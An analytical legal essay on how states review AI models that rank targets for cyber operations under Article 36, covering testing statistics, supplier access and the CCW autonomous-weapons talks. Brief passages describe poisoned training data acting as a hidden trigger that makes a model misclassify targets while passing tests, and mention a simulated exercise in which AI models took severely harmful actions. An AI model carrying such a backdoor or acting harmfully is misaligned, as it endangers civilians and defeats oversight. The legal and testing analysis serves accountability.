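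Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous systems can create a "responsibility gap", in which a system causes serious harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, so nobody can fairly be blamed. The claim is strongest for an agent that finds and attacks its own targets, since no reviewer has approved them.

State responsibility fills part of the gap, because it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed going further with "war torts", which would make states answer for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody had criminal intent. The same gap can arise from human error, since there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible when an intelligence analyst's honest mistake leads to civilian deaths.

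Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think better design and training can ensure that someone both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. They warn that blaming people who lacked real control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. State A could not close the gap by holding a reviewer responsible for decisions that the reviewer had 2.4 minutes to make.

The gap in individual criminal liability is therefore real but fairly narrow, and weak enforcement matters more. Nayak and colleagues examined 11 documented cyber operations attributed to states. The technical evidence of who was behind them was comparatively strong, but there were almost no legal consequences or compensation. NotPetya's victims, for example, had no forum that could make a state compensate them.

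Secrecy adds to the problem, since the haulage firm may never learn who destroyed its records or that a model had selected it as a target. State A could keep a log of who set the threshold, what evidence each reviewer saw and how long they looked at it. Without this log, even State A's investigators would struggle to tell a reckless approval from an honest mistake.

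## Which states review cyber capabilities under Article 36, and what do they review?

State A's officers check nominations one at a time, but its lawyers could examine the model earlier, while the cyber command is building or buying it. As a party to Additional Protocol I, State A must review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" under Article 36. It is much less clear whether a model that only ranks targets is any of the three.

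### What a review has to cover

Reviewers ask whether any rule of international law that binds the state, not only IHL, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty to review starts as early as the study stage and applies in peacetime too. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so states can decide how and when to review, as the CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* explains.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to predict every way someone might misuse it. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) gives the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War as the classic example of a weapon that fails review, because its guidance was so crude that hitting a military objective was almost a matter of luck. An accurate missile would pass, even though its crew could aim it at a school.

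The CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* applies this test to hypothetical malware that looks for a controller used in the automated maintenance of military equipment. When it finds the controller, it makes the maintenance machines damage the equipment. Along the way, it copies itself through civilian systems and briefly slows them down. The attacker can direct this malware at a military objective because it does damage only where it finds the controller. The brief slowdown of civilian systems would not itself amount to an attack, so the malware is probably not indiscriminate by nature. A "kill switch" that stops it from spreading would strengthen the case for approving it.

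### Do states outside the Protocol have to review too?

If Article 36 reflects customary law, it also binds the United States, Israel, India and the other states that haven't joined Additional Protocol I. The evidence that it is customary is fairly weak. The ICRC's study of customary IHL lists no duty to review weapons, and *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons* (Tsagourias and Biggio, 2022) points out that some parties to the Protocol don't conduct reviews. The United States and Israel conduct reviews without being parties, but according to Biller and Schmitt, the Pentagon's law of war manual presents its review requirement as policy, not law.

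The ICRC argues that all states must review their weapons because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires them to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions. A state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it never checks whether its weapons are lawful. This is a good argument for some kind of check, but it doesn't show that the check must begin as early as Article 36 requires.

Rule 110 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 reflects a similar compromise. Under the rule, all states must ensure that the cyber means of warfare they acquire or use comply with the law of armed conflict that binds them. The experts disagreed about whether this duty also covers methods of warfare and whether it applies while a state is still developing a capability. Most did not think it required a formal review and considered it enough for the state to consult a legal adviser at the relevant level of command.

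The Harvard Manual similarly takes the view that customary law requires states to review weapons before fielding them, but finds too little state practice to extend this requirement to methods. The Protocol's negotiating history supports this view, because delegates recognised that adding "methods" would change the law significantly.

In December 2025, Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Nicolò Borgesano described a positive trend in reviews of cyber weapons, though scholars were still divided. For now, a state outside the Protocol could probably meet its obligations by having one lawyer examine a destructive tool shortly before operators use it. Such a state may not have to review a new method of warfare at all.

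### What states have said

The CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* reproduces statements by eight states, and its *Means and methods of cyber warfare* adds Austria's position from April 2024. The table's last column covers only published descriptions of how a state conducts reviews. A state may well have a procedure that its statement doesn't mention.

| State | Does it accept the duty for cyber? | What the duty covers | Published procedure |
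|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2020) | Yes | Capabilities that amount to a weapon, means or method "in certain circumstances" | Yes, in a 2018 paper on its review process |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | New cyber weapons, means and methods | None in its statement |
| Brazil (2021) | Yes | Development, acquisition and adoption of cyber capabilities | None in its statement |
| Canada (2022) | Yes, for parties to the Protocol | Some cyber capabilities, but not all | None in its statement |
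| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes, for all states under customary law | Cyber means and methods, including ransomware meant for use in war | None in its statement |
| Czech Republic (2024) | By implication | Means and methods of warfare in general | None in its statement |
| Germany (2021) | Yes | Any new means or method of cyber warfare | General approach only |
| Switzerland (2021) | Yes | Cyber means and methods | A 2017 paper with the Netherlands on review mechanisms |
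| United States (2012) | Says states "should" review | Weapons that employ a cyber capability | Yes, in detailed military rules |

Australia and Switzerland submitted their papers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. In 2016, the British defence ministry also published an account of its weapon reviews, which Tsagourias and Biggio cite.

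Australia and Canada both say that only some cyber capabilities need a review, but neither statement includes a test for identifying them. The Czech Republic cites Article 36 mainly to show that IHL covers new forms of warfare, and does not expressly promise to review cyber tools. Austria says military cyber capabilities may be less standardised than conventional weapons, so it wants reviewers to consider the specific cyber environment in which a state is likely to use them.

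A statement of law is also poor evidence that reviews take place. Costa Rica takes the broadest legal position in the table, but it abolished its army in 1948, so it has little reason to develop ransomware for war. The American and Australian documents are better evidence because they give officials instructions. But none of the nine statements names a cyber capability that a state has reviewed.

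### The two American stages

In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that US lawyers evaluate a new weapon to determine whether the law of war would prohibit any use of it, and then review each operation that uses it. If State A followed this practice with a tool for wiping databases, its lawyers would first ask whether operators could direct the tool at one database and contain its effects. Before an operation against the air force depot, they would ask whether the depot was still a military objective and whether the attack met the other targeting rules.

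The Pentagon's manual extends the first stage to weapons that employ cyber capabilities, but notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon. Its example of a prohibited capability is a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably within civilian internet systems. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) says the Pentagon essentially lets the individual services decide which other cyber capabilities need a review.

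The U.S. Air Force introduced a review requirement for cyber capabilities in *AFI51-402* (2011). Its replacement, *The Law of War* (2018), covers any device, program or script meant to disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate an adversary's data, systems or networks, or to deny their use. This is much broader than the legal definition of an attack, so a script that slows an enemy database for ten minutes needs a review even if nobody would call its use an attack.

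The instruction also states that cyber capabilities are "neither weapons nor nonlethal weapons", but the Air Force still requires a review of them. Its lawyers can therefore examine a tool without first deciding whether code can be a weapon.

However, the definition excludes software for training, software for use inside the Pentagon's own networks, and tools "solely intended to provide access" to an adversary's systems. The last exclusion covers a lot of what a cyber command does. A back door that only lets State A's operators into the radar-parts factory's systems would not need a review, but it would need one if programmers added a function that wiped the factory's disks.

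An office that requests a review has to describe the capability, including how its guidance works, and explain its intended use, such as the types of target. It also has to supply the expected effects, with any test results and computer modelling. The lawyers then consider at least three questions:

- Does a specific rule of domestic or international law prohibit or restrict the capability?
- Is it calculated to cause unnecessary suffering or injury?
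- Can operators direct it against a specific military objective and, if not, would it harm military and civilian objects without distinction?

The unit that uses the capability, not the reviewer, must decide whether a particular attack would be lawful. Programmers don't need a new review for minor changes that leave the intended effects the same, but this exception is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning.

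Lawyers in the Air Force Judge Advocate General's office conduct most reviews, though they may delegate cyber reviews to lawyers at major commands. The Air Force General Counsel's office handles the most secret programmes. The Air Force instruction requires permanent files of completed reviews, which suggests an established practice, but it gives no figures for how many capabilities have passed or failed. Davis and Biller reported in 2022 that the Air Force was revising the instruction.

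### Germany's view that review and planning often coincide

Germany points out that cyber tools usually exploit weaknesses specific to a target. A rifle, by contrast, can pass one review and then be used in thousands of engagements. Programmers may write a cyber tool while officers are planning the operation, in which case lawyers examine both together. Germany still regards the weapons review and the precautions in attack as separate requirements, but accepts that they may overlap in substance. It also wants planners to use any legal limits that reviewers find as a basis for the operation.

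This approach makes sense for software like Stuxnet, which was designed for one unusual set of equipment. A lawyer who knew nothing about Natanz could not have assessed it properly. The approach also matches the Tallinn majority's view that a legal adviser working with the commander may be enough, at least for a state outside the Protocol.

In their GCSP analysis, Vestner and Borgesano suggest that Germany's approach could be useful for AI systems. It seems less suitable for State A's model, which ranks 100,000 systems and could serve many operations. A lawyer advising on one operation would see only that operation's nominations, and might notice a grocery haulier on the list but not that the model regularly ranks poorly defended civilian companies above military depots. State A would need a general review of the model as well as legal advice on each operation, much like the two American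 stages.

Combining the review with planning also leaves lawyers less time. Biller and Schmitt doubt that meaningful reviews will always be possible at the pace of cyber operations, even with legal advisers on the planning team. They mention that states might eventually have to automate legal reviews. A state that did so would be using one piece of software to approve another, which would make it even harder to say which person had assessed the weapon.

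### Is code a weapon?

Rule 103 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 defines means of cyber warfare as cyber weapons and their associated systems, including software "used, designed, or intended to be used to conduct a cyber attack". Methods are the tactics, techniques and procedures by which a party conducts hostilities. Malware that destroys a turbine is therefore a means, while phishing is a method. All the manual's experts treated malware as a weapon.

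Schmitt, who directed the Manual, later took a different view with Biller. They examined how accepted weapons cause harm and concluded that a means of warfare must do so directly. A bullet transfers energy to the body it hits, and a biological agent damages cells. Code only gives instructions to a computer, and the computer or attached machinery then does the damage.

Biller and Schmitt compare code to a false message from an air traffic controller, who tells a pilot in bad weather that the aircraft is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The pilot descends and crashes. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon. They regard code as the same kind of communication and conclude that it cannot be a weapon or means of warfare, although a cyber operation can still be a method of warfare.

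Biller and Schmitt's view would greatly reduce the number of reviews. Suppose State A writes a separate tool for each of 200 targets. If code is a weapon, each tool may need its own review. On their view, State A would review only its general techniques, such as encrypting a military network to disable it. They also agree with those who think the customary duty to review doesn't extend to methods, so on their view a state outside the Protocol might not have to review anything. Every operation would still have to comply with the targeting rules.

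Fidler, a specialist in global health and cybersecurity, questions whether the directness of the harm should matter so much. Lawyers condemn smallpox as a weapon because of all its effects, including the indirect effects of infection. The nature and scale of a cyber capability's indirect effects may therefore be relevant.

Fidler's objection seems right. Article 36 doesn't mention directness, and one purpose of a review is to catch weapons whose effects a state cannot limit. Self-spreading malware creates that danger even if each infected computer technically damages itself. A review of self-spreading malware as a general method could also miss a fault in one program. Biller and Schmitt are more persuasive about the workload, but states could reduce it with shorter reviews for small changes.

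Tsagourias and Biggio think the Tallinn definition is too narrow. Stuxnet qualifies as a weapon because it physically damaged equipment. But as they read the Manual, the definition excludes Shamoon, malware that deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, so a state could develop similar malware without reviewing it. Their definition would add software that neutralises or incapacitates objects.

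Brown and Metcalf (2014), in *Easier Said than Done*, argue that a definition broad enough to treat every cyber technique as a weapon would be impractical. They would count a capability as a weapon if its primary purpose is to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Under that test, an ordinary program for managing computers would not become a weapon just because an intruder once used it to delete files.

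States have not settled whether cyber capabilities are means or methods of warfare. According to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, most position papers refer to "cyber means and methods" together and give no criteria for telling them apart, but suggest that states would classify capabilities case by case. Parties to Additional Protocol I can more easily leave the question open because Article 36 covers both. Their lawyers still need to know whether to review each tool or only the general technique.

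### Does a model that only ranks targets need a review?

A model that only ranks targets damages nothing by itself. State A's officers receive the list, decide which systems to attack and attack them with other software. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the model also disables the targets it selects.

| Definition | Model only ranks | Model also disables targets |
|---|---|---|
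| Tallinn definition of a weapon | No | Yes, if it is meant to cause injury or damage |
| Tallinn definition of a means | Arguable | Yes, if the operation is an attack |
| Biller and Schmitt's definition of a means | No | No, because code is not a means |
| Tallinn definition of a method | Arguable | Yes, as part of how State A conducts hostilities |
| U.S. Air Force definition of a cyber capability | Probably not | Yes |

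The case for treating the model as a means rests on the phrase "associated cyber systems" in Rule 103. State A built the model to choose systems for attack, so it could be software "intended to be used to conduct" an attack. But the same argument might cover a map or an intelligence database, and few lawyers would send either for a weapons review. *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (Boothby 2013) limits means to weapons, platforms and associated equipment "used directly to deliver force", which a ranked list does not do.

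Biller and Schmitt count equipment as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon's operation, such as a radar that guides a missile to its target. State A's model is more like an intelligence analyst who suggests the target. Oddly, under their approach, a model designed to select targets for missiles might be part of a weapon system, but the same model could not be if it selected targets for hackers, because Biller and Schmitt think the hackers have no weapon.

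Australia's rules once came closer to covering a model that only ranks targets. A 2005 instruction included "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon. The later guide defines a weapon as a device, "whether tangible or intangible", that is designed or intended to injure people or damage objects in war. "Intangible" makes it easier to include malware, but a model that only ranks targets doesn't seem to fit this definition.

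A target-ranking model would probably fall outside even the Air Force's broad definition. A ranking does not disrupt or manipulate an enemy system, and the Air Force exempts even tools that only break into one. Its lawyers might still learn about the model indirectly, because a request to review a disk-wiping tool has to describe the intended targets and how the tool's guidance works.

The best argument for a review is that State A has adopted a new method of warfare. The method would be the whole procedure, in which a model nominates systems, officers approve them and operators disable them. This definition fits the Tallinn Manual's reference to "procedures" and doesn't require calling the model a weapon. It would also let reviewers examine the score threshold and the time officers have for each nomination, which may matter more than the code.

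One objection to this is that the Tallinn experts excluded communications between friendly forces from methods of warfare, and a list sent to an officer could be described as such a communication. Another is that Tsagourias and Biggio understand "method" as how a weapon is used structurally rather than tactically. Replacing much of the human search for targets with a model is arguably a structural change, but a lawyer could reasonably disagree. The argument is weakest if State A uses the list only for espionage.

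State A should therefore treat its procedure for effects operations as a new method and review it, though current law doesn't clearly require this. A state outside the Protocol is even less clearly obliged to do so, since the customary duty may not cover methods. Both states would still have to verify targets and take the other precautions in attack, whether or not they had reviewed the model.

State A would still be responsible if it bought the model from a company. According to the GCSP analysis, a state that acquires software developed for civilian purposes should review it if the state intends to use it in conflict. If another government has already reviewed the software, the acquiring state still has to meet its own obligations.

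The need for a review becomes much clearer once a programmer connects the ranked list to an intrusion tool that disables targets automatically. Tsagourias and Biggio note that the functions of malware are hard to separate when each is integral to the final effect, and target selection would now be one of those functions. If State A had bought the model as an advisory tool and never reviewed it, its lawyers might not hear about the programmer's change. State A should therefore require a legal review before anyone connects the list to such a tool.

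## Can a legal review assess a model that learns and is updated?

State A's model may perform differently a year after it passes its tests, because its accuracy depends on the network it ranks and its engineers may retrain it every month. A missile's performance will usually change little in that time.

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call reviews of such systems essential but insufficient. Reviewers often cannot see how an AI system reaches its output. The system may work badly in conditions that its training data did not cover. An adversary may also have tampered with that data so that the model misclassifies certain targets but still passes ordinary tests.

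Since reviewers cannot tell from a model's code how it will behave, they have to test it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that without a technical explanation, good test results "may be more luck than judgement". For example, a model that had learned to recognise a stock-keeping program instead of military use could do well in tests and then fail when State B's air force changed its software.

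### The nine-step review

Alec Tattersall of the Royal Australian Air Force and the weapons lawyer Damian Copeland propose a nine-step review in a chapter of the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. They designed it for autonomous cyber capabilities that can cause damage, but State A could also use it for a model that only ranks targets.

| Step | What State A's reviewers need | What may be missing |
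|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and performance | Training records, the meaning of the score, test results, safeguards | Code and records that a supplier keeps secret |
| 2. Normal or expected use | Written limits on countries, target types and operations | Uses that officers add later |
| 3. New weapon, means or method | An account of how a nomination leads to an attack | An agreed definition |
| 4. Specific prohibitions | The treaties that bind State A | Little, as no treaty specifically bans such models |
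| 5. General rules of IHL | Error rates and estimates of civilian harm | Test cases that resemble State B's networks |
| 6. Other international law | The location of systems and the source of the data | Settled rules on privacy in wartime |
| 7. Public interest and the Martens Clause | The government's policy on such systems | An agreed reading of the clause |
| 8. Domestic law | National limits on what the military may hold or use | Usually little |
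| 9. Conclusion | A decision, any conditions and the triggers for another review | A way to check that users obey the conditions |

Step 3 returns to whether a model that only ranks targets needs a review. Tattersall and Copeland count selecting and prioritising targets among the combat functions that a review of an autonomous capability should examine. Buchan goes further and treats decision-support systems that inform targeting, including the Gospel and Lavender, as means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. If Buchan is right, State A must review its model.

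Step 5 needs the most evidence. In a conventional review, reviewers presume that people will use the weapon lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails once software does part of the targeting. Reviewers must then also check whether the software applies the targeting rules correctly. The 2021 GCSP article likewise finds that reviews of AI used in targeting must cover targeting law. State A can rely on its officers to apply some of these rules while they check every nomination, but not if the model acts on its own list.

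Engineers also need a number where the law uses words such as "feasible" and "reasonable". Tattersall and Copeland give the example of requiring 98 to 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective, and expect states to set such figures above the legal minimum for now. State A would have to check that the model's stated certainty matches its results. If the model marks 1,000 systems as 98 per cent certain, about 980 of them should be military objectives.

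Under step 6, reviewers would have to consider human rights law as well as IHL. State A's model may draw on traffic records from much of State B's population. Buchan notes that the law is unsettled on how far the right to privacy applies abroad and in wartime, and that parties to the European Convention on Human Rights may have to meet a strict eight-part test for mass surveillance. A reviewer who knows only the law of weapons could miss these privacy issues.

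The Martens Clause in step 7 keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Some lawyers treat these as independent legal standards. Buchan thinks state practice supports using them only to interpret other rules. If so, they would rarely determine the outcome of a ranking model's review.

Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School, in a post for the ICRC (2019), lists 16 properties that reviewers of military AI might consider. Many overlap with the nine steps, but two would add useful questions about State A's model:

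- **Reconstructability:** can investigators later work out why it nominated a particular system?
- **Dependencies:** which outside data and software does it need, and what happens if one of them changes?

### Where the test evidence comes from

Tattersall and Copeland propose a five-stage testing loop. Reviewers first examine the data and the parts of the code that apply legal rules. Testers then try the software on a copy of the target device, on a simulated network called a cyber range, and on a physical scale model. Where possible, they finish by testing it in a live environment. If the software fails at any stage, it goes back to an earlier one for changes.

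A live test is risky for malware but fairly easy for a model that only ranks targets. State A can run the model on its real map of State B, withhold its target list from operators and have analysts check a sample. The sample must include systems that the model didn't nominate, or the analysts won't find the military objectives it missed.

The physical stages add less for such a model, since it damages nothing. They would matter again if State A connected the model to an intrusion tool, because testers would then need to check whether the two programs together stopped at the right system.

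### What 3,000 trials without an error would prove

Suppose testers draw 3,000 civilian systems at random and the model wrongly nominates none of them. If its true error rate on civilian systems is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. To find the upper limit, the testers look for the value of *p* at which a test without errors would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

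They can then be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 99 wrong nominations among the 99,000 civilian systems on State A's map. If the model made one error in the 3,000 trials, the upper limit would rise to about 0.16 per cent. Testers would need about 4,740 trials with only one error to bring the limit back to 0.1 per cent.

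State A can't simply apply the reliability standard for munitions to its model. Tattersall and Copeland cite a US defence advisory board that put the reliability of typical conventional munitions at 95 to 99 per cent. That figure measures how often a munition works as intended, not whether its target is lawful. An error rate of 1 per cent on State A's map would mean 990 wrongly nominated civilian systems.

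**Failed tests matter too.** A model with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If engineers built 20 versions with that error rate and tested each separately, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed. A reviewer who saw only the successful test would be misled, so State A should require its engineers to report every attempt.

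Requiring zero errors can also lead State A to reject an acceptable model. A model with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted level, would fail this test about 78 per cent of the time. State A could instead use a larger test that allows a few errors, if it sets the number allowed beforehand.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 systems belong to 100 companies with 30 machines each, and the model always classifies all of a company's machines the same way. The testers then have only 100 independent results, and the upper limit is about 3 per cent.

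The trials must also resemble the target network. State A might test the model on its own companies because it knows what they do. But suppose 10 per cent of State B's civilian systems are of a kind the test did not include, such as clinics that rent space in commercial data centres. If the model nominated 5 per cent of these 9,900 systems, it would make 495 errors, even if it made none elsewhere. Its true error rate would be 0.5 per cent, five times the supposed upper limit. More trials on State A's companies would not reveal this.

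Random trials are also a poor way to detect deliberate tampering. If State B had altered the training data so that one unusual file name made the model classify a grocer as a depot, that file name might not appear on any of the 3,000 test systems.

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so testers have to establish the limit again. If it takes 20 minutes to confirm what a system is for, 3,000 systems take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days for State A's four reviewers. Testers can reuse systems whose status was confirmed recently, provided the engineers have never seen those systems or adjusted the model to suit them. If State A retrained the model every week and wanted 3,000 fresh systems each time, it would need 156,000 a year, more than its map contains.

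### Which changes require another review?

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods. *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities* (Jevglevskaja, 2021) lists how to decide when a capability is new among the most pressing questions for reviewers. Under the Tallinn Manual's approach, "significant changes" require another review, but "minor changes" that don't alter operational effects do not. Vestner and Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggest applying the same distinction to AI systems, though they acknowledge that it is hard to make in practice.

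| Change to State A's model | What it alters | Is it significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New training set | The parameters and possibly the whole ranking | Presume so until tests show otherwise |
| New threshold | How many systems the model nominates | Yes if State A lowers it, usually not if State A raises it |
| New target country | The expected use and the network, but not the software | Yes |
| Replaced underlying model | Almost everything about its behaviour | Yes |

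A new training set is the hardest change to classify, because nobody knows how much it matters until testers run the new version. Testers should compare the lists of systems each version nominates as well as the error rates, because two versions could each wrongly nominate 99 civilian systems with none in common. Analysts who had learned to spot the old version's typical mistakes would then be looking for mistakes the new version doesn't make.

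Changing the **threshold** may take one line of code, but it can have an operational effect. If State A lowered it and the share of civilian systems that the model nominates rose from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, wrong nominations would rise from 99 to 396. Testers may be able to measure this without new trials by counting how many of their original test systems score above the new threshold. However, the result would be too favourable if the engineers chose the threshold because it produced no errors on those same systems.

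If State A points the model at a **new target country**, the software stays the same but the old tests may no longer apply. Another country's air force might rely much more on civilian hauliers, or rent all its servers. Tattersall and Copeland say that a new kind of target or network may require another review if it changes the potential effects enough.

State A might also have built its model on a company's language model, which the company then replaces with a newer one, though the instructions and the list of permitted targets could stay the same. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than an older one, so a replacement can change behaviour a great deal. Better results on the company's tests don't show that the new model is better at recognising air force depots.

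States and scholars disagree about whether AI needs continuous review. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their life, including their time in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires another review only after a material change. For example, defensive software that stays on a state's own networks would need a new review if programmers modified it to follow attackers into the attackers' networks, but an AI-enabled drone would not need one just because engineers made it lighter.

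Buchan's position fits the word "new" better but is hard to apply to software that keeps learning while in use. A post on the ICRC blog (2019) argues that deploying such a system would in effect invalidate its earlier review. State A can avoid much of this problem by switching off learning during operations and releasing numbered versions that testers have checked.

Even a fixed version of the model can become less accurate if State B reorganises its networks. Nobody has modified the model, so it is hard to call new under Article 36. Goussac and Liivoja offer a better legal basis for checking it again, which is the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for IHL. That duty isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before their use.

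### What can a reviewer demand from a supplier?

A private company may have most of the evidence that State A's reviewers need. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service rather than goods, because the supplier keeps changing the product after delivery. Contracts or trade secrets may also prevent the supplier from sharing information.

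Article 36 places the duty to review on the state and gives its lawyers no power over the company. Their leverage comes from the contract and from their ability to withhold approval. State A should therefore settle its demands before it buys the model. Reasonable ones would include:

- all test results, including failures, and a description of the training data
- access to the model for State A's own tests on systems that the company has never seen
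- advance notice of every update, with the option to keep the approved version
- records that let investigators reconstruct a nomination
- prompt reports of faults that other customers find

Tattersall and Copeland suggest that if the company refuses access to its code, a state could judge the software only by its effects, perhaps with a higher level of confidence, or seek assurances from the developer. For a learned model, testing the effects is more useful than reading the code. The refusal matters more if it also covers the training data, because reviewers then can't tell whether that data included their test cases.

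Such assurances cannot replace State A's own review, partly because, as Buchan points out, a buyer may use the product in ways the seller never considered. A company might have tested the model as a tool for finding weaknesses in its customers' own networks, where wrongly flagging a server wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time.

State A will also want to keep its map of State B secret from the company, so the company can't test the model on the network that matters most. State A needs its own testers for that, and a state without them would be in a weak position to approve the model. Buchan thinks reviewers who are not satisfied that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure may have to impose strict conditions on its use, or refuse approval if those would not work.

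### One review, repeated reviews or advice on each operation?

A single review before fielding gives lawyers time to consult engineers and specialists in other areas of law. It can also stop a bad system before officers depend on it. One review is enough for a product that stays the same and is used in similar conditions each time, but not for a model that engineers retrain every month.

Vestner and Borgesano's 2025 analysis for the Lieber Institute supports repeated reviews. Programmers often have to modify cyber tools for a particular target, so military lawyers already deal with software that changes between operations, and sometimes during hostilities. Vestner and Borgesano suggest that reviewers of AI could borrow these lawyers' methods, including cyber ranges, standard ways of examining software, and collections of past incidents and hypothetical cases.

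This is persuasive about procedure, but cyber practice is a less reliable guide to how much to test. A programmer who changes how a tool enters a network can often say which functions the change affects, whereas retraining State A's model may alter the score of every system on the map. Vestner and Borgesano call for greater diligence with systems that learn and accept that realistic simulations remain difficult in both fields.

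Repeated reviews can also be too slow. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a May 2025 symposium discussion about how the need to modify autonomous weapons quickly to counter enemy deception fits with the duty to review the modifications. The problem also arises in Ukraine. *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), from the Harvard Law School research programme HLS PILAC, reports that the ICRC brought lawyers, military practitioners and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss how to review weapons when many groups develop and modify them.

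Legal advice on each operation uses the most recent facts. Only a lawyer working with the commander can consider whether the depot still serves the air force and how many clinics an attack might close. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI, or the expertise to apply every relevant area of law. They could also miss a fault in the model as a whole, which is also a risk with Germany's combined approach.

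Buchan proposes that reviewers give commanders conditions they can apply. In his example, an armed vehicle recognises combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in other conditions. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist. State A's reviewers could similarly tell officers not to rely on the model's score for any system in a shared data centre.

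State A should combine the three approaches and do most of the work in the initial review. Tattersall and Copeland recommend that the reviewers' decision specify what would trigger another review, when it should happen and who has authority over it. State A could approve one version for use against State B, with a minimum threshold and an expiry date. Engineers could retrain it without a full legal review if the new version passed a test that the lawyers had already approved. If State B disguised its depots and State A needed a new version overnight, it would not have time for 3,000 fresh checks. Officers could still use the new version to find leads if they verified each target without relying on the model's score.

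## Does the debate on autonomous weapons carry over to cyber operations?

For about ten years, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets by themselves once activated. These talks, from which State A's lawyers might hope to borrow conditions for approving an AI agent, have mostly concerned physical weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, prepared a field manual of scenarios for the delegates. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes those scenarios as covering air, land and sea.

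### What the Geneva talks have produced

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

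Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its human operator. Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

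The description does not mention cyber capabilities. To fit it, an AI agent that disables computers would have to count as a weapon and be capable of killing. Lawyers disagree about whether code can be a weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not mention loss of life in its main definition, so an agent that only wiped databases was more likely to meet that definition.

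Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch said for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On this reading, a general-purpose agent is more likely to qualify than a narrow tool, such as a program that can only wipe one type of stock database and could hardly kill anyone. An agent that can enter almost any network and operate what it finds there might be able to open a dam's gates. If code can be a weapon, that agent could meet the description even if State A used it only against databases.

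The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular military formation. A system that chooses targets within a broader category still meets the description. An agent confined to 20 databases that officers have approved would therefore probably fall outside the description, while one told to disable any air force stock system would meet it. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on capability, since the same agent could carry out either order.

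State A's ranking model might be covered as a component of a larger system. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari thinks the newer wording, "operating together", is looser and could include parts of a network merely because they could contribute to an engagement. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the model could be part of a lethal autonomous weapon system when it passes targets to an autonomous missile, and might need an Article 36 review. It would be outside the description if it passed them to a tool that could only wipe databases.

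On human control, the report requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with international law, as In den Bosch told the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. The 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and avoided "meaningful". It listed measures that states should take:

- have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
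- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning
- make sure people can deactivate the system in time, or build in a way for it to disable itself

States changed the text considerably before they adopted it. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The draft is therefore a better guide to what many states wanted than to what all of them accepted.

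### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts' report did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty. More than 70 states were ready to use the group's work as a basis for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient foundation, although it did not reflect all the progress made.

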